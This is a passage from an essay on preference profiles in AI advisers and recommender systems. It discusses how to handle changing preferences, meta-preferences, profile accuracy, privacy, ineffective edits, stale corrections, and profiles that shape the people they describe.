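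This is better than silently choosing one version of Alice, but it favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Preferences can drift for years without the person being able to say why. Lang acknowledges that users can't always find an explanation for a change, and in such cases he wants the adviser to leave its models unchanged until it learns more. But an adviser that keeps acting on the old model is still choosing the old preferences over the new ones. It would be fairer to mark the entry as disputed and stop basing advice on it in the meantime.

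The designer also can't leave all of this to the user's preferences. Lang argues that if the user could set the rule for what counts as a real change of values, the adviser might have to use that rule to judge a change in the rule itself. So someone has to choose at least part of the procedure in advance.

### Users who steer their own preferences

A user might want to specify how their preferences should change, as well as correct the ones recorded in the profile. Alice may admit that she loves burgers and still want the assistant to help her come to like vegetables. *What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis on recommender systems, simulated users who had meta-preferences about how their tastes should develop and gave the system feedback that shifted its predictions toward those goals.

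The thesis used *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool that lets researchers make users' preferences change after each choice. The mechanism moved preferences in the direction the users wanted. Recommendations became less accurate, as we would expect when a system shows people things they don't yet like. A less welcome result was that recommendations and preferences became much more alike during the simulation.

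The mechanism's success depends on the simulation's rule for how people's preferences change. Someone who asks for more opera and gets it may come to love opera, or may learn to scroll past it. The thesis also doesn't present the mechanism as a complete solution, because it addresses only whether individuals get what they want. If many people want to want the same few admirable things, each of them could be satisfied while the variety of tastes shrinks.

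### How a visible profile can go wrong

Users may accept descriptions that are flattering or vague. "You enjoy thoughtful stories" would please most people and rule out almost nothing. Approval ratings alone don't reveal this, so a developer should also show people a few entries from strangers' profiles to estimate how often they accept descriptions that weren't written about them. Suppose users accept every correct entry and 40% of wrong ones. An acceptance rate of 88.5% would then mean that only about 81% of entries were correct. A developer can also test whether an entry contributes to the system's predictions by removing it and checking whether they get worse.

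Users do not welcome some entries even when they are accurate. Research reviewed in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* found that people who saw their advertising and social media profiles were often surprised, and described the inferences as useful but also creepy or invasive. The people interviewed about assistant memory were uneasy about facts they had never stated, such as their location. A profile page can also reveal a pregnancy or an illness to anyone who borrows the phone. Hiding sensitive entries while still acting on them would defeat the purpose of the page. A company would do better to stop using inferences it is unwilling to show, and to put the remaining sensitive ones behind a password.

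The clearest sign that edits have no effect is that people keep making the same ones. A platform can count how many users remove a subject and then remove or hide it again within a month. It can also apply edits immediately for a random half of willing users and a week later for the other half, then compare the two groups' feeds during that week. Satisfaction scores can't replace these measurements, because people can be pleased with controls that do nothing.

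Corrections that never expire can hold people to old preferences. In the Instagram system, inferred interests may expire when the supporting activity fades, but users' own corrections stay in force until the users change them. This keeps the system from overruling corrections, but it also means that the most powerful entries never expire. If 2% of corrections went out of date each month, more than a fifth would be wrong after a year. Setting a date for users to review their corrections would help, provided that the question doesn't push them toward the stored answer. Asking which subjects they want more of, with "no strong view" among the options, is more neutral than asking "Do you still love painting?", which encourages a yes.

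The profile can also change the person it describes, which Lang calls the Interference Problem. People who think a machine knows them better than they know themselves may accept a false claim about their values and then change to match it. He expects the risk to be highest for people who are isolated or impressionable, or who consult the adviser constantly. He proposes that the adviser keep to factual statements in neutral wording by default. Ashton and Franklin argue that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and understand how, so letting users see the process is not enough to make the influence acceptable.

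A feed can strengthen this effect by acting on the entry. Alice reads that she is interested in painting and leaves the entry alone. The feed shows her more painting, she watches some of it, and the system counts her viewing as further evidence of her interest. To separate the effect of reading the entry from the effect of the extra videos, a developer could randomly split users with the same inferred interests into two groups, give both equally strong recommendations, and show the profile to only one group. If the groups rated painting differently three months later, reading the profile would have caused the difference. The comparison should include entries that users edited, since people who leave an entry alone may already have liked painting.
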